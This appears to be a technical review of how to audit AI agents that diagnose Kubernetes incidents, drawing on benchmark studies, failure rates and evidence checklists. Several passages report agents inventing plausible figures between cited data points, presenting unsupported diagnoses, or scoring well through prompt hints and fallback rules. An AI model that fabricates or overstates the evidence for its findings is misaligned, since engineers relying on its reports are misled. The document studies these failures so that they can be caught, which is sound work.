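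No published study appears to have tested activation monitoring on agents that diagnose cloud incidents, and *Beyond Training* describes it as research-stage. It requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means running an open-weight model or relying on the provider. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that collecting the data while the model runs also places new demands on the serving software. Even a good probe would provide information about the model rather than the cluster, so an engineer would still have to check the tool calls.

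### An agent designed for auditing

Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, built an agent whose structure produces much of this record automatically. Their Graph Traversal Agent works in five stages:

1. Software builds a graph of the incident from Kubernetes objects, alerts, logs, events and distributed traces. Each link has one of six types, such as "calls" or "selects", and a label giving the source of the evidence. In the currency service case, the Service should have no "selects" link to any Pod.
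2. The agent puts the components most likely to be at fault at the front of a queue, based on active alerts. If no rule identifies a clear target, the model proposes one.
3. The model investigates each component in turn, using a fixed list of read-only tools. It classifies the component as a root cause, an intermediate step, a symptom or unrelated.
4. A separate validation stage checks each proposed root cause. The evidence for the cause must not date from after the first alert, the cited fault must match a record that the agent observed, and distributed traces must support any active metric alert. In ambiguous cases, the validator can request one more read-only query.
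5. The software assembles the propagation path and the final list of causes.

Deterministic code decides which stage runs next, while the model interprets evidence and proposes hypotheses. The software saves a checkpoint after every step so the investigation can resume after an interruption. It also logs which model handled each scored call, because it may switch models when a provider's usage limit is reached.

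Kuvshinova and Jin tested the agent on recorded incidents from ITBench, with Qwen-Flash as the agent's model and Qwen-Plus as the judge. They scored root causes by F1, which falls when the agent misses a cause or names a wrong one, and is 1 for a perfect answer. On 23 scenarios, F1 was 0.91, up from 0.61 for an earlier version of the system.

They then investigated where the gain came from. The prompts for both versions contained hints about particular kinds of fault, so they removed the hints from the new version and ran it again. These are the results on the 19 scenarios with scores for all three configurations:

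| Score | Earlier version, with hints | New version, with hints | New version, without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root causes (F1) | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Propagation path | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Locating the first affected service | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Most of the gain depended on the hints. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the new version because the earlier one kept its hints, but it shows that the new architecture does not find 95% of causes by itself. Each configuration also ran only once per scenario.

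The clearest improvement that remained was on five scenarios that used ChaosMesh, a fault-injection tool. The earlier version solved none of them, and the new one solved all five with or without hints. But the correct answer in these cases was the ChaosMesh object itself, which was visible in the graph and would not exist in a production failure. In an exploratory run, Kuvshinova and Jin hid these objects and asked for the first affected service instead. The agent found it in eight of 12 scenarios.

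Kuvshinova and Jin warn about other shortcuts that can make an agent look accurate. Scenario names or benchmark-specific service names in a prompt can give away the answer. A fallback rule can name a cause when the model reaches no verdict, and the model then gets credit for the rule's answer. A new system can also appear to improve because its judge was more lenient than the one that scored the old system. Kuvshinova and Jin wrote a check that counts how many answers came from fallback rules, but they had not produced its report for these runs, so some of the headline gain may come from those rules. A team can avoid this uncertainty by recording whether each verdict came from the model or from a rule.

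Two failed trials on a live cluster show the value of the detailed log. In both, the cause was a wrong address in the shipping service's settings. In the first trial, the agent queried the right object, but the software cut off the result before the line with the address. In the second, the connection to the store of distributed traces had silently failed. The agent mistook a valid address for a fault, and the validator approved the wrong cause while the shipping service was still in the queue. The log let Kuvshinova and Jin identify what had gone wrong at each stage. These failures are also a reason to record truncated results and failed queries differently from empty results.

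### Storage, sensitive data and length

The text of an investigation takes little storage. Wang and colleagues stored an average of 599 tool responses for each OnlineBoutique case in 3.46 MiB, and 1,708 for each TrainTicket case in 8.75 MiB. That averages 5–6 KiB per response, so ten typical calls would need about 60 KiB. Long production logs can be much bigger.

Sensitive data is a harder problem, because logs and database rows can contain customers' details, and configuration settings can contain passwords. Saving raw observations creates another copy of this data, which different people may be able to read. Kuvshinova and Jin's agent cannot read Kubernetes Secrets, the objects meant for passwords and keys, but credentials also appear elsewhere. Software can remove them before storage, but it may also remove evidence. In the shipping failure, for example, the faulty value was in an environment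 variable, a common place for passwords. Replacing each sensitive value with the same placeholder wherever it appears lets a reviewer see whether two values match without seeing either. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) recommends telling the reviewer whether evidence is current, stale, missing or "privacy-sanitized", so that nobody mistakes a removed value for a missing one.

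A full record can also be too long to read during an outage. The same paper advises showing only what is relevant to the decision, including the proposed operation, its targets and its limits. For a diagnosis, the table of claims can come first, with links to the observations so readers can check each claim. Software can search the rest. OwlSight, for example, divides long reasoning into overlapping windows and averages the two highest scores, so a short suspicious passage still affects the result. This method can miss a contradiction between passages that are far apart. A model-written summary is quicker to read but can introduce errors, so it should link to the same observations.

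## Checking tool calls and claims against the data

With a complete record, a reviewer can compare the agent's claims with the data it retrieved. This takes five checks, which work best in order because interpreting a reading is pointless if it came from the wrong hour.

| Check | What ordinary code can establish | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the call run? | The log has an entry for it, with a success status and a complete result | Whether a failed call leaves a gap that matters |
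| 2. Did it query the right component and time window? | The component exists and the window includes the alert | Whether this was the place to look |
| 3. Did the code do what the agent wanted? | It finished without errors and gives the same result again | Whether it answers the question |
| 4. Does the cited observation exist? | The quoted lines and numbers appear in the stored result | Whether a paraphrase is fair |
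| 5. Does it mean what the agent says? | Units, arithmetic and the order of timestamps | Whether the reading is abnormal, and what it implies |

Riddell and colleagues gave their agents' reviewers a similar routine. The reviewers first checked whether the agent's structured answer agreed with its prose answer. For each proposed cause, they then checked whether the agent had understood the metrics, and later compared timestamps to see whether the cause came before the effect.

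### What each check can catch

When a log search returns nothing, there may have been no errors, or the search may have failed. A claim of "no errors" is supported only if the search ran successfully and came back empty. Even then, an empty result doesn't prove that a component is healthy, because it may have stopped reporting. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 Plus treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 44.2% of its failed investigations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 30% of its failed investigations.

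A query for the wrong period is harder to notice, because it returns real data. Suppose an engineer in a city one hour ahead of UTC reports errors at 10:05, and the agent searches from 10:00 to 10:30 in a database that uses UTC. The search starts almost an hour after the errors did, when the service may be healthy again. Code can convert every query's period to UTC and check that it includes the time of the alert.

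A script can also flag any claimed start time that falls on the edge of the queried window, so that someone looks at an earlier period. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.2 unusual readings from 30-minute windows and asked when each fault began. In one set of 78 cases, 53% of its answers fell on the edge of the window, where none of the faults had started. The prompt included an instruction to favour the earliest anomaly, and Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first readings were often left over from the previous fault. When they deleted that instruction, the share fell to 15% and the median error in the start time dropped from 700 seconds to 34.

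When an agent writes code to analyse data, the code can run without failing and still calculate the wrong thing. It might average memory use over a whole day when the agent needed the minute before the errors. Running it again shows only that the result is repeatable. The reviewer has to compare the code with the instruction, or run a simpler query that should give the same result.

Checking that an observation exists is mostly a text search. The quoted line or number should appear in the result of the tool call the agent cites, because the same number elsewhere in the log may describe another component.

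The last check is the hardest because an agent can get all the facts in a claim right and still misinterpret them. Some of these errors are mechanical. For example, Kubernetes writes half a processor core as 500m, which an agent could misread as 500 cores. A counter of all requests since startup will be higher after an incident than before it, whatever happened in between, so an agent could mistake a normal increase for a surge in traffic.

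Catching other errors requires knowledge of the system. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigated a sudden delay in a telecom system at about 02:15. The agent found the right period but blamed a network-error counter on one machine because that counter had made the largest jump. The real cause was a container that had run out of processor capacity. Its usage had risen from near zero, by a much smaller absolute amount. A script would have confirmed the agent's numbers, but an engineer who knew the system would have ignored the counter because it was always erratic under load.

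### What ordinary code can verify

Several systems already automate the mechanical checks. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) built one in which the software that executes each tool call also signs a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the number of results, key facts from the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The model cannot forge a receipt because it has no access to the signing key. A program then compares the model's claims with the receipts.

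Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The program caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. It raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Inferences were harder to catch partly because the program relied on the model to label them as inferences. The responses came from tasks such as searching email, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

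In *Part II: Inside Alert AI Analysis* (2026), the log-analysis company Logz.io describes a similar system for incidents. The software gives every tool result a short identifier, and the agent must attach one to each finding. Code checks that the identifier exists and that the call behind it returned some data. It also extracts every count, rate and percentage from the report and classifies it as grounded, misattributed, fabricated or uncited. Logz.io added the check on numbers because an agent can cite real data points in its report and then invent plausible values between them. If the agent names a root cause without any supporting finding, the code changes the verdict to "insufficient data".

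Logz.io publishes no error rates for these checks, and it acknowledges that if an agent queries the wrong window, its claims can accurately reflect the wrong data. The software removes the identifiers before engineers see the report, to make it easier to read, so a reviewer needs the full version, which the company keeps for audits.

A script usually cannot determine whether a curve on a graph is abnormal, and language models often get it wrong too. *ARFBench* (2026) contains 750 questions about metrics from 63 production incidents at Datadog, a monitoring company. GPT-5, the best model in the original tests, answered 62.7% correctly, although current models would probably do better. Models and human experts tended to make different mistakes. Always choosing the better of a model's answer and an expert's would have scored 87.2%, which is a reason to have a person check the most important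 graphs.

An explanation needs to match the data as well as the conclusion. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that small specialised models often misdescribed the data in explanations that were consistent with their answers.

### A worked example: did memory rise first?

Suppose an agent blames a service's memory use for an incident and writes, "Memory rose almost an hour before the errors." That sounds like a slow memory leak. The monitoring system records memory once a minute in UTC, but the service writes its logs in local time, one hour ahead. In this invented case, the record contains three relevant timestamps:

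| Event | Time as recorded | Time in UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Last normal memory reading | 09:06:00 UTC | 09:06:00 |
| First high memory reading | 09:07:00 UTC | 09:07:00 |
| First error in the log | 10:05:40 local time | 09:05:40 |

1. The reviewer finds the call behind each half of the claim. Both calls ran, both concern the right service, and all three timestamps are in the stored results.
2. The agent compared 09:07 with 10:05 without converting either, which is where "almost an hour" came from. The reviewer converts the log's time to UTC.
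3. Memory was normal at 09:06:00 and high at 09:07:00, so it rose at some point in that minute.
4. The errors began at 09:05:40, which is 20 seconds before the last normal memory reading. The claim is false.

The rise in memory may be a result of the errors, for instance because failed requests were waiting in memory for another attempt.

A script can apply the same test to any claim of this kind. If *a* is the time of the last normal reading, *b* the first high reading and *e* the first error, the data support the claim when *b* comes before *e* and contradict it when *e* comes before *a*. When *e* falls between *a* and *b*, the order is unknown. For example, if the first error were at 10:06:30 local time, these readings wouldn't show which came first. Gopal and Krishnan describe the same limitation in data that the OpenRCA benchmark samples once a minute, where a fast effect appears simultaneous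 with its cause. In such cases, the agent should look for more frequent readings or say that the order is unresolved.

The script must also allow for clocks that disagree. Here the gap is 20 seconds, so the claim is false unless the two clocks differ by at least that much. A person still has to check what the timestamps refer to, because a monitoring system may label a one-minute average with the start or the end of the minute, and a log may record a timeout 30 seconds after the request began.

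### How often agents fail these checks

The most detailed count is in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, which Kim, Park and colleagues published in February 2026. They ran the original OpenRCA benchmark's own agent on all 335 of its incidents, which come from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. They did this with five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B and Solar Pro 2, all now out of date.

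The agent had to identify the faulty component, when the fault began and why. Depending on the model, it got everything right in only 3.9% to 12.5% of incidents. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types. A language model proposed the labels, and the researchers checked them. One run could have several types of failure.

| Failure | Question for the reviewer | Overall rate | Range across models |
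|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted data | Did the agent misread what the data meant? | 71.2% of runs | 66.9–79.5% |
| Incomplete exploration | Did it skip a relevant metric or component? | 63.9% of runs | 53.7–73.5% |
| Symptom taken for the cause | Did it blame a component that was only affected? | 39.9% of runs | 34.2–45.4% |
| Code generation error | Did its code fail to run correctly? | 27.2% of runs | 1.8–65.5% |
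| Limited telemetry | Did it use only one kind of data? | 26.9% of runs | 12.2–39.3% |
| Timestamp error | Did it analyse the wrong period? | 23.3% of runs | 14.0–33.9% |
| No cross-validation | Did it fail to confirm a finding elsewhere? | 18.6% of runs | 11.9–35.4% |
| Instruction-code mismatch | Did the code answer a different question? | 18.8% of steps | 0.5–25.5% |
| Meaningless repetition | Did it repeat an approach that had failed? | 8.3% of steps | 0–17.6% |
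| Misattributed evidence | Did it misunderstand what a result represented? | 3.4% of steps | 0–6.4% |
| Out of memory | Did the program crash for lack of memory? | 2 of 41 bank incidents | Not given |
| Out of steps | Did it reach the step limit? | 4.1% of runs | 0–10.4% |

Three of the rates are shares of steps, so they can't be compared with the others. Their counts also imply a sample of about 2,150 steps, but the 1,675 runs averaged 11.1 steps each, or about 18,600 in total.

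In the most common failure, the agent retrieved data and then gave a coherent explanation that the values did not support. The evidence was often available in Gopal and Krishnan's study too. In 69 of 70 cases from the online market, the faulty component had at least one unusual reading in the data they extracted for the model, but their basic pipeline got only 17.1% of those cases fully right.

A script can help reveal incomplete exploration by listing the candidate components and metrics that the agent never queried. OpenRCA's agent had lists of candidates in its prompt but often ignored whole categories. In some runs, it examined processor metrics and never looked at the network.

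Most timestamp errors came from time zones. Kim and colleagues recommend converting the data before the agent sees it, which is more dependable than telling the agent to be careful.

### When one agent misunderstands another

OpenRCA's agent pairs a controller model with an executor model. The two exchange only natural-language instructions and summaries, so the controller never receives the Python code that the executor writes.

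Suppose the controller instructs the executor to check whether memory rose before the errors. The executor instead compares the day's average with the previous day's and reports that memory was elevated. The report seems to answer the question but doesn't show when memory rose, and the controller has no way to detect the mismatch. Mismatches between instruction and code affected 22.5% to 25.5% of steps with Solar Pro 2, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini. In a related failure, the controller misinterpreted what a result represented.

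The lack of shared history also caused loops. If the controller had no record that an instruction had failed, or why, it could repeat it until it ran out of steps. With GPT-5 mini, this happened in 17.6% of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none of these communication problems despite using the same arrangement.

For each important result, a reviewer of such a system should compare the controller's instruction, the executor's code and the code's full output.

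### Did the shared design cause the failures?

The five models Kim and colleagues tested came from different companies and varied in capability and cost, but every one misinterpreted data in at least two-thirds of runs. The models had only the agent framework, the software that organised their work, in common, so Kim and colleagues conclude that it was the main bottleneck.

The experiment cannot establish that, because it tested no second framework for comparison. The rates would look much the same if all five models were bad at reading telemetry, or if the incidents were hard for any agent. At least 87.5% of each model's runs did not reach a fully correct answer, so any flaw that usually accompanies failure would be common in all five. Kim and colleagues do not report separate rates for correct and incorrect runs. Some failures, including code errors, also depended heavily on the model.

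Other studies have varied the framework. Lu and colleagues ran nine frameworks on Qwen 3.5 Plus, and the share of cases in which the agent named a correct service ranged from 42.6% to 79.6%. Claude Code scored highest and OpenRCA's agent scored 46.6%, which supports the view that the OpenRCA agent's design was holding the models back. But the three best frameworks were within two points of one another, and switching one of them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 added 10.8 points, so the model mattered more once the design was good enough.

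Huang and colleagues tested OpenRCA's agent with newer models and compared it with general-purpose coding agents. These are the shares of fully correct answers on the most recent fifth of OpenRCA's incidents:

| Model | OpenRCA's agent | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8% | 44.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 25.9% |

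These models scored far higher than the 3.9–12.5% that Kim and colleagues reported with the same framework. The two sets of incidents differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but better models clearly helped. Gopal and Krishnan got 11–29% from the same agent with GPT-5.2, depending on the dataset. The general-purpose agents did better with only two of the four models. With fewer than 70 test incidents, small differences could be due to chance.

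The framework seems to influence which mistakes an agent makes. Lu and colleagues compared the failures of six frameworks on two models, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two agents make each type of mistake in the same proportions. Pairs of agents with the same framework but different models scored 0.950 on average, and pairs with different frameworks scored 0.767.

Lu and colleagues also found misinterpretation outside OpenRCA, in ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent that queries the telemetry directly. In 86% of its failed investigations with Sonnet 4.6, the agent misunderstood which side of a call a measurement described, so it could confuse the service making a request with the one receiving it. A team that replaces its framework can therefore expect some old problems to disappear but misreadings to continue.

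### What the repairs changed

Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the failures. To improve communication, they had the executor return its code and complete output, including error messages, along with the summary. They also gave the executor the controller's full analysis, part of the previous output and the overall objective. Communication failures fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 with GPT-5 mini.

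The extra text increased the average step from 68,000 to 85,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. But runs needed 9.2 steps instead of 11.9, so total token use fell slightly and running time fell by 22.3%. The change also gives reviewers the material they need, which alone is a good reason for a team with a controller-executor agent to make it.

The evidence that it improves diagnoses is much weaker. On 41 bank incidents, the number of fully correct answers rose from zero to two with GPT-5 mini, from one to three with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from two to three with Solar Pro 2. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Gemini also gained as much as GPT-5 mini, even though it had almost no communication failures to fix.

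For memory crashes, Kim and colleagues added a monitor that stopped the program before it ran out of memory and reported the reason to the controller. The controller could then request a version that used less memory. This eliminated the crashes.

Misinterpretation was harder to fix. Kim and colleagues tested two prompts on 70 bank incidents with Claude Sonnet 4. The first required a hypothesis for each category of metric, which made the agent consider metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use. The second described the common failures and told the agent to avoid them, but the agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Neither prompt meaningfully improved the diagnoses.

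Kim and colleagues conclude that better prompts cannot solve this problem. That goes further than their evidence, which covers two general-purpose prompts on the least accurate of their five models. More specific instructions have helped elsewhere. Gopal and Krishnan had a model use diagnosed incidents to write rules about which readings distinguish one fault from another. When they added these rules to the prompt for a second deployment of the same online market, the share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. With rules that a model wrote from only the fault names and the list of metrics, the share was 19.2%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from real incidents. Deleting the instruction to favour the earliest anomaly, without adding rules, raised the share to 24.4%.

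These accuracy scores do not directly show whether the model misread less data. Lu and colleagues counted misreadings before and after adding extra checks and a summary of the available data to six frameworks. Accuracy improved with every framework, and the agents skipped fewer important queries. But the share of runs in which the agent misunderstood which service a measurement described did not change significantly (11.8% before, 13.6% after). Kim and colleagues suggest a separate component that compares the agent's interpretations with the raw data. Code can do this for timestamps and numbers, but checking an erratic counter still requires knowledge of how the system normally behaves.

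## Checking that the evidence reaches the root cause

An investigation can pass all five checks and still leave its diagnosis unsupported. In the currency service case, an agent that stopped after its fourth call would have reported only true observations without looking at the Pods' labels. A reviewer who only compares claims with data can miss this gap, because the agent made no claim about the labels. To find it, the reviewer needs a list of the facts the diagnosis depends on.

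### An answer key for the investigation

Wang and colleagues wrote such a list for each of the 754 failures in Cloud-OpsBench. The failures cover 57 types of fault in eight families, from exhausted quotas to bugs in application code. Gemini 3 Pro turned descriptions of known faults into 800 plans for breaking OnlineBoutique or TrainTicket on a four-node cluster. Other agents carried out each plan and checked that the fault and its symptoms had appeared. This check matters because Kubernetes works around some damage. For example, barring new Pods from one node has no visible effect if another node has room for them. The researchers rejected the 46 plans that did not produce a stable, diagnosable failure.

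The stored results for each failure are a snapshot of the system's state and the incident's logs, events and metrics, so every agent investigates exactly the same failure. On a live system, the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next. With a snapshot, however, agents cannot try a repair, and a query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result.

The answer key for each failure is an evidence graph. It lists the facts needed to justify the diagnosis, the combinations of facts that are sufficient, the facts that should come before others, and the tool results that can establish each fact. The researchers knew the fault, so they could work out which parts of the system were relevant. They then searched the stored responses for every result that revealed each fact, so that an agent could take any reasonable route. Two people with experience running Kubernetes reviewed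 every graph, and a third settled disagreements. This led to revisions in 9.4% of the graphs. The average graph has three facts, with about three ways to establish each.

### Scoring the currency service case

The graph for the currency service failure has four facts:

| Fact | Content | Ways to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The currencyservice Service has no endpoints | Request its endpoint list |
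| M2 | Its selector requires app=currencyservice and env=production | Describe the Service, or list it with extra columns |
| M3 | The Pods do not have env=production | List the Pods with their labels, describe a Pod, or describe the Deployment that creates the Pods |
| M4 | The selector and the Pods' labels do not match | Read the application's configuration file, which contains both |

The evidence is complete when this formula is true:

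M1 AND [M4 OR (M2 AND M3)]

An agent always needs the symptom, M1. It can then establish the mismatch in one step with M4, or in two steps by comparing M2 with M3.

Wang and colleagues calculate two scores from the formula. Coverage gives partial credit, and closure is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is not. For coverage, an established fact counts as 1 and a missing one as 0. Each AND takes the average of its parts, and each OR takes the highest. An agent that stops after M1 and M2 gets these results:

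1. M2 AND M3 is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5.
2. M4 is 0, so the OR takes the higher value, 0.5.
3. M1 is 1, so the whole formula is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75.

Coverage is 0.75 and closure is 0, even though the diagnosis is correct. The agent has found two of the three facts on its route. The coverage score depends on how the formula groups the facts, and it is not the probability that the diagnosis is right.

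The graph also places M1 before the configuration facts. A separate score gives credit for a fact only if the agent observed it after the facts it depends on, or looked at it again later. For GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, this requirement lowered average coverage from 0.70 to 0.62. Query order doesn't affect closure, and a reviewer can usually ignore it too, because the same facts support a diagnosis equally well in any order.

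### How often correct diagnoses lacked evidence

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models in the same ReAct agent. On average, the models identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of OnlineBoutique cases and 49% of TrainTicket cases. GPT-5 did so in 68% of cases on each system, but it reached closure in only 39% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 40% on TrainTicket.

The next table compares GPT-5 with Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. Wang and colleagues report the two middle rows, and the other two follow from the models' overall accuracy.

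| Outcome | GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | GPT-5, TrainTicket | Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, complete evidence | 35% | 39% | 33% | 21% |
| Correct, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Wrong, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |
| Wrong, incomplete evidence | 28% | 31% | 36% | 57% |

Almost half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked part of the evidence, but complete evidence was still a useful sign of accuracy. On both systems, GPT-5 was right at least 90% of the time with complete evidence and about half the time without it. Qwen3-14B was right 54–60% of the time with complete evidence and 6–20% of the time without it. Some of this difference probably comes from easy cases, in which both the evidence and the answer are easier to find.

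Longer investigations were not reliably more complete. GPT-5 rarely repeated a query but often stopped too early. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, averaged nearly 16 steps on OnlineBoutique, but 45% of its calls repeated earlier ones and it reached closure in only 19% of cases.

Closure could also be low because the answer keys were too strict. To test this, Wang and colleagues read 100 trajectories in which GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct diagnosis without closure. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message or event without checking the setting or resource behind it. In 22, the evidence fitted more than one cause and the agent guessed. In only five did the agent establish the cause by a valid route that was missing from the graph. The researchers were auditing their own benchmark, but the gap would disappear only if they had misjudged many of these trajectories.

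Three of their cases show what was missing:

- **A label:** OnlineBoutique's shipping service had no endpoints, and its selector required app=shipping_service. The agent diagnosed a mismatch without looking at the Pods, whose label was app=shippingservice.
- **A port:** TrainTicket's login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001, and the connections failed. The agent correctly blamed the port but never looked up the one the database Service exposed, 3306.
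- **The code:** The response time of OnlineBoutique's product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, measured at the point that 90% of requests stay below. The agent blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which contained a three-second pause.

In the first two cases, the fault was a mismatch between two values, and the agent had read only one of them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a specific error message often predicts the right cause, but they still require direct confirmation because someone has to repair the fault. In the database case, an engineer who knows only that port 34001 is wrong still has to find the correct one.

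All eleven models are older than the GPT-6 models that led the October tests, so current closure rates may be higher. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) found a similar gap outside Kubernetes, in agents that trace errors through data pipelines. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an earlier table uses the previous day's exchange rates. An agent can name that table after reading little more than the dashboard and a log. Seven proprietary models averaged 48% accuracy, and on average 18% of each model's correct answers were unsupported, meaning that the agent had inspected less than half of the reference evidence. Cloud-OpsBench requires agents to inspect all of the reference evidence, so the two benchmarks' rates are not comparable.

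### What more complete investigations cost

The agent's design had a large effect on closure. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in five designs, each with up to 50 tool calls. Reflection adds a step in which the agent checks its draft diagnosis against the evidence and can investigate further. OpenCode, like Codex, is a general-purpose coding agent.

| Design | OnlineBoutique: correct | Closure | Tokens per case | TrainTicket: correct | Closure | Tokens per case |
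|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81% | 68% | 55,000 | 55% | 38% | 129,000 |
| Plan-then-execute | 76% | 64% | 60,000 | 62% | 50% | 127,000 |
| Reflection | 84% | 68% | 77,000 | 57% | 36% | 231,000 |
| Codex | 86% | 83% | 126,000 | 67% | 81% | 205,000 |
| OpenCode | 84% | 81% | 106,000 | 63% | 71% | 361,000 |

Reflection and OpenCode were equally accurate on OnlineBoutique, but OpenCode's evidence was complete much more often.

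Using more tokens did not reliably produce better evidence. On TrainTicket, Reflection used almost 80% more tokens than ReAct and reached closure slightly less often. Codex beat OpenCode on both measures with 43% fewer tokens. Codex was also the most complete design on both systems, but it used 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens as ReAct. The extra tokens may be worthwhile if an engineer would otherwise have to run the missing checks during an outage.

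### What closure cannot show

Closure shows that the necessary facts appeared in the tool results, but not that the agent understood them. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave many wrong answers despite having complete evidence, and stronger agents have the same problem. On TrainTicket, Codex reached closure in 81% of cases and was right in 67%, so in at least 14% it had complete evidence but gave a wrong answer.

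An agent may give the right answer without basing it on that evidence. It could run every available query, reach closure by accident and then guess. Cloud-OpsBench measures unnecessary calls separately but does not lower the closure score for them. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own measure, which records coverage of a reference path but cannot show that the answer depended on it. Their measure also accepts only one path per case, so an agent that takes another valid path can lose credit.

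Closure also depends on the choice of fault. Wang and colleagues built each graph around the single fault they had injected in that case. In a live incident, the reviewer has to choose the checklist based on the diagnosis under review. A fault can be real and fully documented but unrelated to the users' problem, like the monitoring component in SREGym that could not start. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that connects the fault to the symptom, as well as a complete checklist.

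### Evidence checklists for live incidents

When the correct diagnosis isn't known, a reviewer can start from the fault family the agent named and ask what must be true for its diagnosis to be correct. The checklist below adapts Wang and colleagues' list of relevant objects for each family, and its examples come from their 57 fault types.

| Fault family | Example | Evidence the diagnosis needs |
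|---|---|---|
| Admission control | A namespace has used up its processor quota | The quota, the amount the new Pod requests, and the rejected request |
| Scheduling | No node has the label a Pod requires | The waiting Pod, its requirement, and the nodes' actual labels |
| Startup | The name of a container image is wrong | The failed start, its error message, and the image name in the configuration |
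| Runtime | A service uses the wrong database port | The connection error, the configured port, and the port the database exposes |
| Service routing | A selector matches no Pods | The endpoint list, the selector, and the Pods' labels |
| Performance | A node is losing network packets | The affected Pods, the node they run on, and that node's health compared with others |
| Infrastructure | The kubelet, which manages Pods on a node, has stopped | The node's status, the kubelet's status, and the effect on Pods there |
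| Application code | A function contains an unnecessary delay | The slow requests or errors, and the code that causes them |

Many of these diagnoses claim that two things do not match. A reviewer can catch a common gap by asking whether the agent observed both. The agent needs to have seen the configured port and the actual one to conclude that "the port is wrong", and the limit and the amount requested to conclude that "the quota is exhausted".

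Teams can extend the lists with official guides and their own past incidents. Kubernetes' *Debug Services*, for example, recommends checking that an unresponsive Service exists, that its name can be looked up, that its ports are correct and that it has endpoints. If it has endpoints, the guide's next steps are to contact the Pods directly and then examine kube-proxy, the program on each node that usually directs Service traffic.

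The performance checklist is the least dependable. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88–89% of TrainTicket's easy and medium cases but none of the hard ones, which were performance faults. The Pods and services could look healthy, and the slowdown had spread to many components before the agent began its diagnosis. For these faults, the reviewer will probably have to rely more on comparisons between components and less on a single decisive setting.

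Giving the agent the checklist too has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues distilled GPT-5's successful investigations into written procedures for each fault family and gave them to three other models. Average closure rose by only two percentage points on each system, and Qwen3.5-27B became less accurate on OnlineBoutique. Giving the models three complete investigations of incidents with similar symptoms worked better on OnlineBoutique, where it raised average closure from 62% to 75%. On TrainTicket, the examples raised closure from 40% to 46% but lowered accuracy from 58% to 56%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past investigation may lead the agent to the wrong checks.

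Making the agent check its work seems more promising. Lu and colleagues added extra checks and a data summary to six frameworks, which raised accuracy in all 14 configurations they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. On 400 incidents with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the checks alone (a self-audit at the start and a review of the draft diagnosis) raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.6% and nearly doubled token use. Adding the data summary raised accuracy to 52.5% and slightly reduced token use.

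### Following the failure along real dependencies

The reviewer should next trace the failure from the symptom to the proposed cause. Each link in this chain needs evidence that one component depends on the other and that the dependency was failing during the incident. A distributed trace can show both. In the currency service case, a failed span for the frontend's call to currencyservice would establish the first link, and the endpoint list and labels provide the evidence for the remaining links.

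Agents often skip this test. Lu and colleagues examined failed investigations by ThinkDepth.ai and found that the agent had claimed a link between two services without checking a span for it in 54% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% of those with Qwen 3.5 Plus. Some models also did worse when the cause was farther from the alarm. Claude Code on Qwen identified the right service in 89.5% of cases when the cause was two links away, but in 57.1% when it was five links away. ThinkDepth.ai on Sonnet showed no such decline.

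A reviewer who follows the links can catch one of the most common errors in Kim and colleagues' tests, in which the agent mistakes a symptom for the cause. As a failure spreads, requests time out, callers retry and queues grow. Wang, Liao and Wu (2026) explain in *TopoEvo* that a service some distance from the fault can therefore look worse than the faulty one, and an agent that looks for the strongest anomaly will blame it. In one of Lu and colleagues' incidents, a disk fault on a database node slowed the services that relied on it. The agent never examined the storage and instead blamed an advertising service that was always noisy.

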